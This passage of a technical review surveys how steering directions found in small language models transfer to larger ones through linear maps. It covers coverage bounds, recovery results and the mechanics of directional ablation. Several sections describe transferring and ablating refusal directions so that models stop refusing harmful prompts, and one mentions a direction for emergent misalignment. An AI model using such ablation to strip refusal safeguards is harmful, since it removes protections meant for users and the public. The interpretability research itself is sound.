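This procedure does not guarantee that a good map exists. Bello and colleagues propose that one does if the two models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data. Under their linear representation transferability hypothesis, each model has a layer such that a linear map with an intercept approximately turns one model's activations at its layer into the other's, for all inputs like the training data.

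One argument for using a linear map to carry a direction from a small model into a large one is that models trained on the same data learn the same set of features. On this view, each model represents these features in a space of its own width, which is a linear projection of a larger shared space. If both models activate the same features with the same strength on a given text, the first model's activations can be mapped back to the shared space and from there to the second model. Both steps are linear, so the combined map is linear too.

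The assumption of equal strength is doubtful, since a larger model might detect features that a smaller one misses. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how close "approximately" has to be, so a poor fit would not clearly refute it.

Bello and colleagues offer some direct evidence from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They took 16,384 feature directions from each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and used a linear map to predict the 2B directions from the 9B directions. The total error was about 114, far lower than for random matrices.

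This evidence is weaker than it appears. If each feature direction has length one, as is common for sparse autoencoders, the full set of 16,384 directions has a norm of √16,384 = 128. A regression with 3,584 predictors, the width of Gemma-2-9B, would leave an error of about 113 even if the two sets were unrelated. The random matrices may have done worse only because their rows were longer. The test also matched features by their position in each list, and there is no reason to expect separately trained autoencoders to list them in the same order. The better evidence for the hypothesis is that vectors carried over from a small model can change a larger model's behaviour.

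GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B share neither a tokenizer nor training data, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to this pair. Armstrong and colleagues fit maps between model families, but their smallest model has 1 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues fit maps from GPT-2 small, but only into GPT-2 medium. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could be used to steer one with 70 billion.

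### What a narrower model cannot supply

Every vector of the form δW is a combination of the rows of W. If the small model has a width of 768, all the directions carried from it lie in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions, out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. No linear map can produce the part of a native direction that lies outside this subspace.

If the native direction were unrelated to the subspace, only about 19% of its squared length would lie in the subspace, and the best carried version would have a cosine of 0.43 with the native direction. Regression should do better, because it fits a subspace that helps predict the target's activations. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the activations on their prompts have an intrinsic dimension of only 18 to 24, but those activations may lie on a curved surface, which can extend into many more linear dimensions.

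Chen and colleagues train the maps between the small and large models together and penalise them for failing to undo each other. An activation can go from the small model to the large one and back almost unchanged, but one that starts in the large model generally loses some information because it has to pass through the narrower space. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a direction for a broad concept such as sentiment should be easier to carry than one for a narrow topic.

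### Whether the map's data cover the direction

Even if a good linear map from the small model to the large one exists, researchers have to estimate it from a limited set of prompts. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how far the estimation error can turn a carried direction away from the direction found in the large model itself.

Let X hold the small model's activations on the map's prompts, one row per prompt, with their average subtracted. Assume that the true relation between the models is y = xA + b plus noise. Averaged over the noise, ridge regression then gives SA instead of A, where

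S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

and I is the identity matrix. The carried direction is on average δSA, while the native one is δA. The coverage score measures how much of δ remains after multiplication by S:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

The matrix XᵀX measures how much the prompts vary in each direction. Along an axis where the squared values sum to s, S multiplies a vector by s/(s + λ). This factor is near 1 if the prompts vary a lot along the axis and 0 if they don't vary at all, so c lies between 0 and 1.

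The proposition is that the angle θ between the average carried direction and the average native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector, so κ is at least 1, and it is large if A stretches this direction much less than others. The proof bounds the part of δ that the map loses. Along each axis, the kept share s/(s + λ) and the lost share λ/(s + λ) add up to one, so their squares add up to at most one. The lost part therefore has length at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). A stretches it by a factor of at most ‖A‖, and dividing by the length of the native direction gives the bound.

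For example, suppose there are two dimensions, XᵀX = diag(100, 1), λ = 10, and the true correspondence A is the identity, so κ = 1. Then S = diag(0.91, 0.09).

| Direction δ | δS | Coverage c | Actual angle | Largest angle the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis (1, 0) | (0.91, 0) | 0.91 | 0° | 25° |
| Second axis (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 | 0° | 85° |
| Diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0.64, 0.06) | 0.65 | 39° | 50° |

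The diagonal direction loses most of its second entry and turns towards the axis along which the prompts vary. The content of the prompts can matter more than their number. Doubling the number of prompts of the same kind would only reduce the error from 39° to 35°, but the error would disappear if the researcher instead added prompts that vary along the second axis until that axis's entry in XᵀX was also 100.

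The second axis has poor coverage, but its carried vector still points in the right direction on average, with only 9% of its proper length. In this example, random error in a single fit is equally large for both axes, so after rescaling it disturbs the second direction ten times as much as the first. Low coverage can therefore lead to a large error, but doesn't always. In experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, directions with higher coverage tended to work better in the target model.

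High coverage doesn't show that the large model has a matching direction, because researchers compute c from the small model's activations and λ. The proposition assumes a linear correspondence between the models on both the prompts used to fit the map and those used to find the direction. It also assumes that the noise averages out within each class. If the large model separates right answers from wrong ones and the small model doesn't, the noise differs on average between the two classes. The native direction then has a part that no map from the small model can supply, even if c is close to 1. This is a risk with a model like Llama-3.2-1B, whose own correctness direction failed on science questions.

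Armstrong and colleagues checked whether the correspondence is curved. A nonlinear map raised the share of variance predicted at half depth by only about 5 percentage points, and separate linear maps for small groups of similar prompts did no better than a single map. Curvature therefore seems to be a minor problem. But the linear map still left more than half of the variance unexplained, and these checks can't show how much of that is irrelevant noise and how much reflects distinctions that only the larger model makes.

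The proposition also doesn't identify which pairs of models correspond well, but comparing distances gives some indication. Armstrong and colleagues measured the distance between every two prompts in each model and correlated these distances between models. The correlation averaged 0.71 within model families and 0.53 across them, and pairs with higher correlations tended to have better linear maps. Researchers can run this check before fitting a map, but it compares the models' overall geometry rather than the specific concept they want to carry over.

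## What happens when small-model directions are tried in larger models

Researchers have transferred directions between more than a hundred pairs of models, but only a minority of them go from a small model to a large one. Testing whether small models can stand in for large ones requires a source (the model that supplies the direction) with fewer than 3 billion parameters and a target with at least 7 billion. Not every study has such a pair. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) transferred reasoning directions between Qwen models, but their main results are for transfers from 4 billion parameters to 14 billion and from 14 billion to 7 billion.

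| Study | Pairs from under 3B to 7B or more | What the researchers carried | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 21 of 110: three sources (1B to 2.6B), seven targets (7B to 72B) | Refusal, correctness, sentiment | Native and random directions |
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B to 9B | Refusal, multiple-choice behaviours | Native directions |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B to 9B | Response language | Native directions, no steering |
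| *VERS* | Qwen3-1.7B to 8B, 30B and 235B | Shorter reasoning | Native and random directions |
| *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* | Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | Whole activations | Activation from another question |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | None in the main results | Reasoning | Chat-trained version of the target |
| Sadeghi and Becker | None (all models 8B to 12B) | Truthfulness, sentiment, "unknown" | Native directions |

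### Recovery depends on the map's prompts

Armstrong and colleagues tried every ordered pair of their 11 models. They measured recovery as

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

where E is the effect with a carried or native direction and E₀ is the value with neither. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answers 34% of TruthfulQA questions correctly unaided and 78% with its own correctness direction. If a carried direction brought it to 74%, the recovery would be 40/44, or 91%.

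The experiment was repeated with maps fitted on different prompts. The table gives mean recovery in per cent, except for sentiment, where it gives accuracy. The target models' own sentiment directions are 89.5% accurate.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal, addition | Refusal, ablation | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 71 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
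| General plus task prompts | 102 | 82 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Task prompts alone | 101 | 79 | 87 | 99 | 88.8 |
| General plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 78 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| Grade-school maths alone | 2 | 4 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Control: random source direction, general map | 0 | 2 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1 | −1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |

Task prompts are unlabelled prompts of the kind the direction acts on, such as film reviews for sentiment. When they are added, refusal steering recovers all of the native effect instead of about half. The random controls have almost no effect on refusal and are close to chance on sentiment. Their negative scores on ARC-Challenge mean that the target model picks fewer right answers with them than without them.

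The general map recovers only 16% of the ARC gain, even though the prompts used to fit it include 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contain questions alone, while researchers apply the correctness direction to a question followed by a candidate answer.

A few task prompts are enough for refusal. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added, mean recovery was 102%, and 97% of 500 runs reached at least 80%. The worst run reached 44%. The averages slightly above 100% don't mean that carried directions are better than native ones, because the researchers built the native refusal directions from raw activations and the carried ones from activations rescaled to length one, then compared them at a single strength. Across all strengths, recovery with task prompts was 95%.

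The coverage score (how much of a direction lies where the map's prompts vary) correlated with these results over more than 16,000 runs, with rank correlations from 0.45 for sentiment to 0.71 for ARC-Challenge. For refusal, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. The general map's coverage of refusal averaged 0.88, and task prompts raised it to 0.995.

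These cut-offs apply only to refusal. On ARC-Challenge, the map with task prompts recovered 88% at an average coverage of 0.83, and on TruthfulQA the general map recovered 77% at an average coverage of 0.64. Researchers also can't use coverage to choose a proxy, because its correlation with recovery was −0.05 among refusal pairs that all used the general map.

Another measurement helps a little in choosing the source. Armstrong and colleagues replaced an activation in the target with the map's prediction of it and measured the KL divergence between the target's outputs before and after. Choosing the source with the lowest divergence for each target raised mean refusal recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have raised it to 80%.

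The 110 pairs all reuse the same 11 models, so they are not independent tests. Once the researchers allowed for this, their confidence intervals became two to three times as wide. For refusal steering with the general map, the interval runs from 37% to 70%. The 21 pairs that matter most here use only three small source models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B.

### What a recovery near 100% shows

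A refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B, when mapped into Llama-3.1-70B, has 101% of the effect of the larger model's own refusal direction. For transfer from the 70B model to the 1B model, the figure is 96%. When the map includes task prompts, this percentage has almost no correlation (0.05) with the difference in size between the models in a pair.

This result demands less of the small model than it seems to. Suppose a proxy's activation is a single number x, which is +1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one. The target's activations average t₊ on positive reviews and t₋ on negative ones. A researcher fits the map y ≈ xw + b on an equal mix of reviews, without labels. The best fit predicts t₊ at x = 1 and t₋ at x = −1, so w = (t₊ − t₋)/2. The proxy's own difference of means is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the carried direction is

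2w = t₊ − t₋

The result is exactly the target's own difference of means. The map contains the target's sentiment direction because the researcher fitted the map on the target's activations for those reviews. The only information from the proxy was which reviews belong together. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the same result holds to the extent that the proxy separates the two classes linearly.

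The refusal results for Mistral-7B fit this explanation. The model refuses only 9% of harmful prompts, but Armstrong and colleagues kept it as a source. It supplied the direction in 50 of the 500 runs with 16 task prompts of each kind. Even if all the runs below 80% recovery were among those 50, about two-thirds of the 50 would still have reached 80%. So a source model seems to need only the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it rarely refuses the harmful ones.

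The controls are inconclusive because the researchers sent random source directions only through the general map. In the one-number example, the map outputs a multiple of the target's sentiment direction for any input. Sending a random direction through a map that includes task prompts would therefore be a stricter control and worth running.

The source model's size does matter for correctness on science questions, which is a stricter test of the proxy. When the map included task prompts, directions from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered between −25% and 89% of the ARC gain, depending on the target model. These directions had already failed in the models they came from. Directions from every source model with 2.6 billion parameters or more recovered at least 86%.

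Carried correctness directions also contain information that is hard to get from the target without labels. Armstrong and colleagues tried the direction along which the target's activations on the same unlabelled answers varied most. On ARC-Challenge, this made the targets worse than using no direction (−14%), whereas carried directions recovered 88%. The team estimates that a carried ARC direction is as useful as about 25 labelled questions in the target. Carrying a refusal direction saves no labelling, because 16 prompts of each kind are also enough to build one in the target itself.

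Removing a carried direction works less well than adding one. Ablation recovered 71% of the native effect with the general map and 82% with task prompts. One likely reason is that the researchers estimated the direction at a single layer but removed it at all of them, so any mismatch at the other layers reduced the effect. When they fitted a separate map and carried a separate direction for each layer, recovery rose to 101% (interval 89% to 112%).

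That is the best evidence so far that removal can transfer as fully as addition, but it comes from one random draw of the prompts. It also leaves out Gemma-2-27B and averages over source models of all sizes, so it doesn't measure small-to-large transfer separately.

### Within one model family

Several other studies stay within a family, and two of them use the same pair, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

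Chen and colleagues carried directions for the language of the response. For each European language, they computed a difference of means from 100 sentences and their English translations. To steer, they set the component along the direction v to the average value z̄ that it has on text in the desired language:

h' = h + (z̄ − h·v)v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h = (2, 1, 3) and z̄ = 7. The component of h along v is h·v = 2, so setting it to 7 adds 5v and gives the new activation (5, 5, 3). An activation whose component was already 7 would not change. When a direction was carried into another model, z̄ was measured again in that model.

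They then gave the models 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language and counted the responses in the desired one. Averaged over languages, carried directions steered the larger model successfully. But when they divided the effect of the carried direction by that of the native one for each language, the ratios clustered near 0 and near 1. A researcher who tested a single language could therefore conclude either that directions transfer almost perfectly or that they don't transfer at all. The carried directions tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following instructions about format gave weaker results.

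This experiment has no random-direction control, but it hardly needs one. A random push is unlikely to make a model answer in fluent Danish.

The evidence from Bello and colleagues is harder to interpret. They report that a refusal direction from Gemma-2-2B had the same effect in Gemma-2-9B as the larger model's own direction over a range of strengths, with 15 responses at each strength. They also steered the larger model on multiple-choice questions about its behaviour, once with its own directions and once with directions carried over from a smaller model. They measured the model's preference for one answer over the other, and the preferences under the two kinds of steering correlated strongly on most tasks.

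However, both sets of preferences come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate perfectly even if the carried direction did nothing and the native one shifted every preference by the same amount. The low squared error between the two sets is better evidence, because a constant shift would increase it. But to judge whether the error is low, a researcher needs the error for an unsteered model or a random direction, and the main text gives neither.

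*VERS* covers the widest range of sizes. Its direction makes a Qwen3 model double-check its reasoning less often, and comes from 35 points in a single solution by the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows what the direction did in that model and in three larger ones. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and the last column shows a control that used random directions sent through the same maps.

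| Qwen3 model | Strength | Tokens saved on maths problems | Accuracy change | Accuracy change on competition problems | Tokens saved, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30% | −2.1 | −7.0 | – |
| 8B | 0.75 | 32% | −0.1 | −3.2 | −7% |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30% | −0.6 | −5.4 | −7% |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35% | −0.8 | −5.6 | −4% |

The direction shortened the reasoning of all three larger models, while random directions lengthened it. This is strong evidence that a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter model can work in a much larger one from the same family. The similar savings at every size are less informative because the procedure selected for them. Using separate problems, it chose the strength for each larger model whose saving was closest to the small model's, among those that kept accuracy acceptable. The chosen strength didn't rise steadily with size, so a researcher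 couldn't have predicted the right value for the largest model from the others.

The small accuracy losses on ordinary maths problems are weak evidence that the larger models still reason well, because those models solve at least 97.8% of the problems unaided. All four models lost more accuracy on competition problems.

The experiment also tested an ordinary difference-of-means direction. When transferred from the 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion-parameter one, it saved 22.0% of tokens, which is 82% of the 26.7% saved by the larger model's own difference-of-means direction.

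Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a direction from a small model can improve a larger model's performance as well as change its style. They subtracted the activations of a 4-billion-parameter base model from those of its chat-trained version and transferred the difference to a 14-billion-parameter base model. Its accuracy on a set of maths questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by the chat-trained 14-billion-parameter model. They used separate questions to tune the strength, the number of prompts and other settings. Gains were larger when the larger model had already learned more of the ability in pretraining, so the direction seems to bring out abilities a model already has rather than add new ones.

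### Why the studies disagree

Some results are less favourable. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering directions usually lost a good part of their effect when carried to another model. Armstrong and colleagues discuss two more examples. *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families*, carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The direction changed the target models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

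The prompts used to fit the maps explain most of the difference between the two largest sets of recovery figures. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on neutral Wikipedia sentences. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance performance, while carried differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the native steering effect. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases.

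These figures are close to those for Armstrong and colleagues' general map, which recovered 54% of refusal steering. Sentiment probes carried over with that map were right 81.7% of the time, against 89.5% for native probes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the carried probes kept 80% of the native probes' above-chance accuracy (31.7 of 39.5 percentage points). The match between the two studies is rough because they use different concepts and measures, but it suggests that their results would largely agree if they fitted their maps on similar text.

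Sadeghi and Becker's maps also explained much more of the variance in their neutral sentences (48% to 70%) than in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment (13% to 47%), so part of the steering loss probably comes from the maps. The advantage of probes over steering is only a tendency, because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria that the researchers had set in advance. Native probes were also close to perfect, which leaves little room for a carried probe to look bad. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than steering in nine cases.

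Probing and steering can differ even without a map. Within each model, Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. A very large λ gives δ itself. A smaller λ turns the direction away from axes along which activations vary a lot within a class. Suppose δ = (1, 1), with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With λ = 0, the direction is proportional to (1/9, 1), almost parallel to the second axis. It separates the class means by 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for δ.

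The researchers compared the steering effects of these directions at equal KL divergence on neutral text. In all three models and for both concepts, the best steering direction was closer to δ than the best probing direction was. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of δ's steering effect. A direction carried over from a small model may therefore detect a concept well in a larger model but still be a poor choice for changing that model's behaviour.

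The data used to fit the maps can't fully explain the results. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer and colleagues fitted maps on each task's own data, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to Bello and colleagues, the linear maps in that paper still gave mixed or negative results.

**Controls.** The finding by Syed matters most for behaviours that almost any disturbance can change. For example, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they don't know an answer, and looked at questions that a model answered wrongly and inconsistently. The native direction raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effects raised it by 1 to 9 points, and by much more when they steered more strongly. *VERS* likewise reports that at high strengths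 even control interventions stopped a model from doubting its reasoning.

Misaligned behaviour may be just as easy to disturb. Refusing a harmless request is a much more specific response, and Armstrong and colleagues found that random directions almost never produced it. So both studies' findings may be correct for the behaviours they measured. When a behaviour is easy to disturb, a transferred direction's effect on it is weak evidence that the direction holds in the larger model, unless a random direction of the same strength has a clearly smaller effect.

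The threshold of 1.7 billion parameters is hard to reconcile with the refusal results. Armstrong and colleagues point out that their two smallest targets, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovered 97% and 102%. Llama-3.2-1B was also a good source for the 70-billion-parameter model. But refusal with task prompts is an easy test, as the one-number example shows.

Their ARC results look much more like what Agarwal reports. The weak sources have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the good ones have 2.6 billion or more, so the two groups fall on either side of 1.7 billion. The ARC averages don't include the same two small models as targets, because the researchers left out any target whose own direction didn't work. That rule is sensible for measuring recovery, but it removes the cases in which a small target might fail.

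The evidence fits a separate size threshold for each concept better than a single threshold for all of them. One billion parameters seem to be enough to distinguish positive from negative reviews or popular misconceptions from correct answers, and somewhere between 1.5 and 2.6 billion are needed for school science. The school science figure rests on two weak sources and may differ in other model families.

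Differences between model families matter mainly when the map lacks task prompts. With the general map, Armstrong and colleagues recovered 45% of the ARC gain within families and 11% across them. For refusal, the figures were much closer, at 58% within families and 53% across them. With task prompts, they found no clear disadvantage across families for any of these concepts. The choice of target model mattered more than the family. Under the general map, mean refusal recovery ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B, so a researcher who tested only Qwen2.5-7B could easily conclude that directions don't transfer.

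### Proxies below 1 billion parameters

The 110 pairs include no model below 1 billion parameters, so they don't cover the lower part of the proxy range, which includes GPT-2 small.

Only *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* tests transfer from a smaller model to a 7-billion-parameter one, and it transfers whole activations rather than a direction. A small neural network takes the activation that Qwen2-0.5B computes for a question and predicts the corresponding activation in Mistral-7B. The prediction then replaces Mistral-7B's activation at the end of a prompt that doesn't contain the question. The transfer counts as successful if the text Mistral-7B then generates is closer to the original question than to 19 others.

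This never worked in 30 trials with Mistral-7B, although the predictions were reasonably good. They matched the right question half the time, compared with 5% by chance. With Phi-3-mini as the target, the text matched in 23% of trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question.

The source model's small size probably does not explain the failure, because activations from Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, also had no effect in Mistral-7B. The test compares each result with an activation from the wrong question but not with the one Mistral-7B itself computes for the right question, so the method of replacing activations could be what failed. The result is also a poor guide to whether directions would transfer, because a direction has to convey only one distinction, while a whole activation has to convey a specific question.

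Chen and colleagues tested their map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium by running the first half of the small model, mapping its activations and having GPT-2 medium finish the prediction. The average next-token loss (lower is better) was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. The same experiment with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave 3.28, well above the 2.52 of the smaller model alone. This is indirect evidence that very small models are not necessarily harder to map from, at least into another small model.

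In the GPT-2 pair, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. This resembles the split between languages in Gemma, and it suggests that even if one concept transfers well from GPT-2 small, another may not.

GPT-2 also lacks chat training, but this alone shouldn't prevent transfer. Armstrong and colleagues transferred directions from four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into chat models. When the map between models included task prompts, the transferred directions recovered 97% of the TruthfulQA gain and 93% of the sentiment effect, though both figures come from one random draw.

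Given these results, a sentiment direction from GPT-2 small would have a fair chance of working in Llama-3.1-8B, while a correctness direction for science questions would probably fail. A refusal direction might do very well if the data used to fit the map included task prompts. But that would only require GPT-2 small to distinguish the topics of harmful and harmless requests, so high recovery would not show that GPT-2 small has anything that works like refusal in the larger model.

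## How removing a direction acts in small and large models

Removing a direction from a model's activations is a better test than adding it of whether the direction explains what the model normally does. Removal can only take away a component that is already there, and it changes the output only if later layers were using that component. Adding a direction can change the model's behaviour even if the model never uses that direction on its own, because a large addition can move activations to values that ordinary text rarely produces, and later layers respond to those values.

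Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran both tests on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The prompts asked for help with mildly awkward tasks, such as writing a message with an unkind premise, and the model answered about four in ten of them with a clarifying question. The direction was the mean activation on those prompts minus the mean activation on the rest, computed at layer 40 from half of the 100 prompts. On the other half, adding the direction at that layer raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. In both cases, the vector added or subtracted was about as long as a typical activation at that layer.

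Removing the direction at all 80 layers had a smaller effect than subtracting it. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 on one half of the prompts and, when the two halves swapped roles, from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. Subtraction could eliminate the behaviour because it can push the component far below its normal range, whereas removal stops at zero. Adding and subtracting the direction, without also removing it, might have suggested that it accounts for all of the behaviour rather than most of it. This is one behaviour in one model, but it shows that removing a single direction can reduce a behaviour other than refusal of harmful requests at 70 billion parameters.

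The same study shows why detecting a direction in a small model proves little. A classifier trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's activations predicted with a balanced accuracy of 87% (guessing gives 50%) which prompts would lead to a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of classifier on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, which had written none of the responses, and it reached 72%. The small model's activations apparently reflected which prompts were ambiguous.

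In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. According to Armstrong and colleagues' summary, information that the models share can be decoded from each of them but has little causal influence on their predictions. A small and a large model can therefore contain the same readable direction, and removing it may do little in either.

### Setting a component to zero or to its average

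Directional ablation usually sets the component along v to zero. The alternative is to set it to its average m over some dataset:

h' = h − (h·v − m)v

In the earlier example with film reviews, v was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the average component was 6.4 for positive reviews and 1.4 for negative ones. With equally many of each, m is 3.9. The activation h = (2, 1, 3) has a component of 2. Setting this to zero gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), and setting it to the average gives (3.14, 2.52, 3). Both versions remove the information, because every review ends up with the same component. The two results differ by

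(3.14, 2.52, 3) − (0.8, −0.6, 3) = (2.34, 3.12, 0) = 3.9v

This difference is mv for every activation. Setting a component to zero therefore has the same effect as setting it to its average and then shifting the activation by −mv. In the example, the shift is 3.9 towards the negative side, which is more than the distance of 2.5 between the midpoint and the average negative review.

The size of this push relative to the gap between the two classes can differ between models. Suppose m is close to zero in the proxy and several times the gap in the target. Zero ablation is then almost a pure removal in the proxy, but it also steers the target strongly. If the target's output deteriorates, the researcher may blame the loss of the concept when the push caused it. Running both versions separates the two explanations, since only zero ablation includes the push. Henry, Armstrong and colleagues, and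 Jalal-Kamali all set the component to zero, so their results include any push this caused.

### How much of the activation the removal takes away

The component along v accounts for a share (h·v)²/‖h‖² of an activation's squared length. For h = (2, 1, 3), that is 4/14, or 29%. A larger share means larger side effects when the component is removed, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before passing it to each layer. With 29% of the squared length removed, rescaling makes the remaining components about 18% larger than they would otherwise be (a factor of 1/√0.71). If the share were only 1%, they would be 0.5% larger. So even when two models use a direction in the same way, removing it disturbs the rest of the activation more in the model where it accounts for a larger share.

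A random direction is a weaker control in a wider model because it accounts for less of an activation's squared length. In a space of d dimensions, the average share is 1/d, which is 0.13% at the width of GPT-2 small and 0.024% at the width of Llama-3.1-8B.

The 29 base models that Henry tested, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, follow this pattern. In the median case, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two classes about 2,550 times as much as removing a random one. But this ratio roughly doubles whenever the width doubles, because removing a random direction has less effect in a wider model. A higher ratio in a larger model therefore does not show that its direction is cleaner. More usefully, removing the concept's direction had a larger effect than removing any of ten random directions in all 472 combinations of model and concept compared. Henry had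 excluded 21 other combinations in which removing the concept's direction did not reduce the separation at all, most of them from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

The same problem affects the random control in Llama-3.3-70B. The real and random directions both had length one, which makes the comparison fair when adding them. But when removing a direction, the size of the change is h·v, and at a width of 8,192 a random direction accounts for only about 0.012% of the activation's squared length on average. Removing the random direction still changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in one half and 44 in the other, but it was probably a much smaller change to the activations than removing the real direction. A direction for an unrelated concept, with a typical component similar to the real direction's, would be a harder test.

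### A few very large entries

In some models, a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than all the others. *LLM.int8()* (2022), a paper about running language models at lower numerical precision, reported that such entries become systematic at around 6.7 billion parameters. This is just below the 7 billion at which the target range begins, so if size alone were responsible, these entries would be systematic in the target models but not in the smaller proxies.

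An example shows how a large entry could spoil an ablation. Suppose one entry is about 1,000 for every review, whatever its sentiment, and varies by about 10 between reviews. A second entry is +2.5 for positive reviews and −2.5 for negative ones. With 128 reviews per class, the difference of means should be (0, 5), but chance variation in the first entry adds an error of about 10 × √(2/128) = 1.25. The estimate is then (1.25, 5), which gives the direction v = (0.24, 0.97).

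This is a good estimate by the usual standard, with a cosine of 0.97 to the true direction. But every activation now has a component of about 0.24 × 1,000 = 240 along v, nearly all of it from the large entry. Setting that component to zero moves the sentiment entry from its normal range of −2.5 to 2.5 to about −235, for both positive and negative reviews. Setting the component to its average instead brings each class's average sentiment entry to within 0.2 of zero and hardly changes the large entry. The sentiment entry still varies by about 2.4 in individual reviews, because some of the large entry's variation carries over to it, but this is much less than the shift of 235.

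Armstrong and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction in six models with at least 7 billion parameters. Only Gemma-2-27B broke down, with repetitive text in every response. The five that did not break down include two models with more than 70 billion parameters. This suggests that large entries do not make ablation fail in this way in all models above 6.7 billion parameters, because the damage should be easy to see in the responses. Henry's experiment includes OPT-6.7B, which is at the reported threshold, but it is less informative here because it measures the separation between two classes. A push that moves both classes equally could ruin the text without changing that separation.

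The breakdown in Gemma-2-27B also seems to depend on which direction is removed. When Armstrong and colleagues instead removed directions transferred from other models, using a different one for each layer, the model refused only 1% of harmful prompts and its responses were almost never repetitive.

Only the carried directions came from activations rescaled to length one. In the example with the large entry, rescaling would solve the problem because that entry would become almost exactly 1 for every review, and its chance variation would disappear. This may have happened in Gemma-2-27B, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the carried directions also differed in other ways.

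Rescaling activations before computing a direction does not always work better. In Phi-3-mini, removing a direction computed from raw activations left 13% of harmful prompts refused, while removing one computed from rescaled activations left 81%. A researcher who chose either method based on results in a small model could get a misleading result in a larger one.

### Editing 12, 32 or 80 layers

Removal at every layer means 12 edits in GPT-2 small, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. It might seem that 80 edits must do more damage than 12. But once the first edit has removed the component, each later one only has to remove what the latest layer has written. If o is that layer's output, then

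new activation = old activation + o − (o·v)v

Ablating the direction v at every layer is thus equivalent to stopping every layer from writing along v. If the later layers write nothing along v, ablating it there changes nothing.

Errors can still build up because each layer works from a changed input. Suppose every layer increases the error it receives by 2%. The error then grows by a factor of 1.02¹² ≈ 1.3 over 12 layers, 1.9 over 32 and 4.9 over 80. In a deeper model, however, each layer may contribute less to the final result. If the increase per layer is 64% divided by the number of layers, the error grows by a factor of about 1.9 at all three depths. The number of layers alone therefore doesn't determine how much damage to expect.

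The experiments don't suggest that depth is decisive either. Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers, broke down, while the two 80-layer models that Armstrong and colleagues tested did not.

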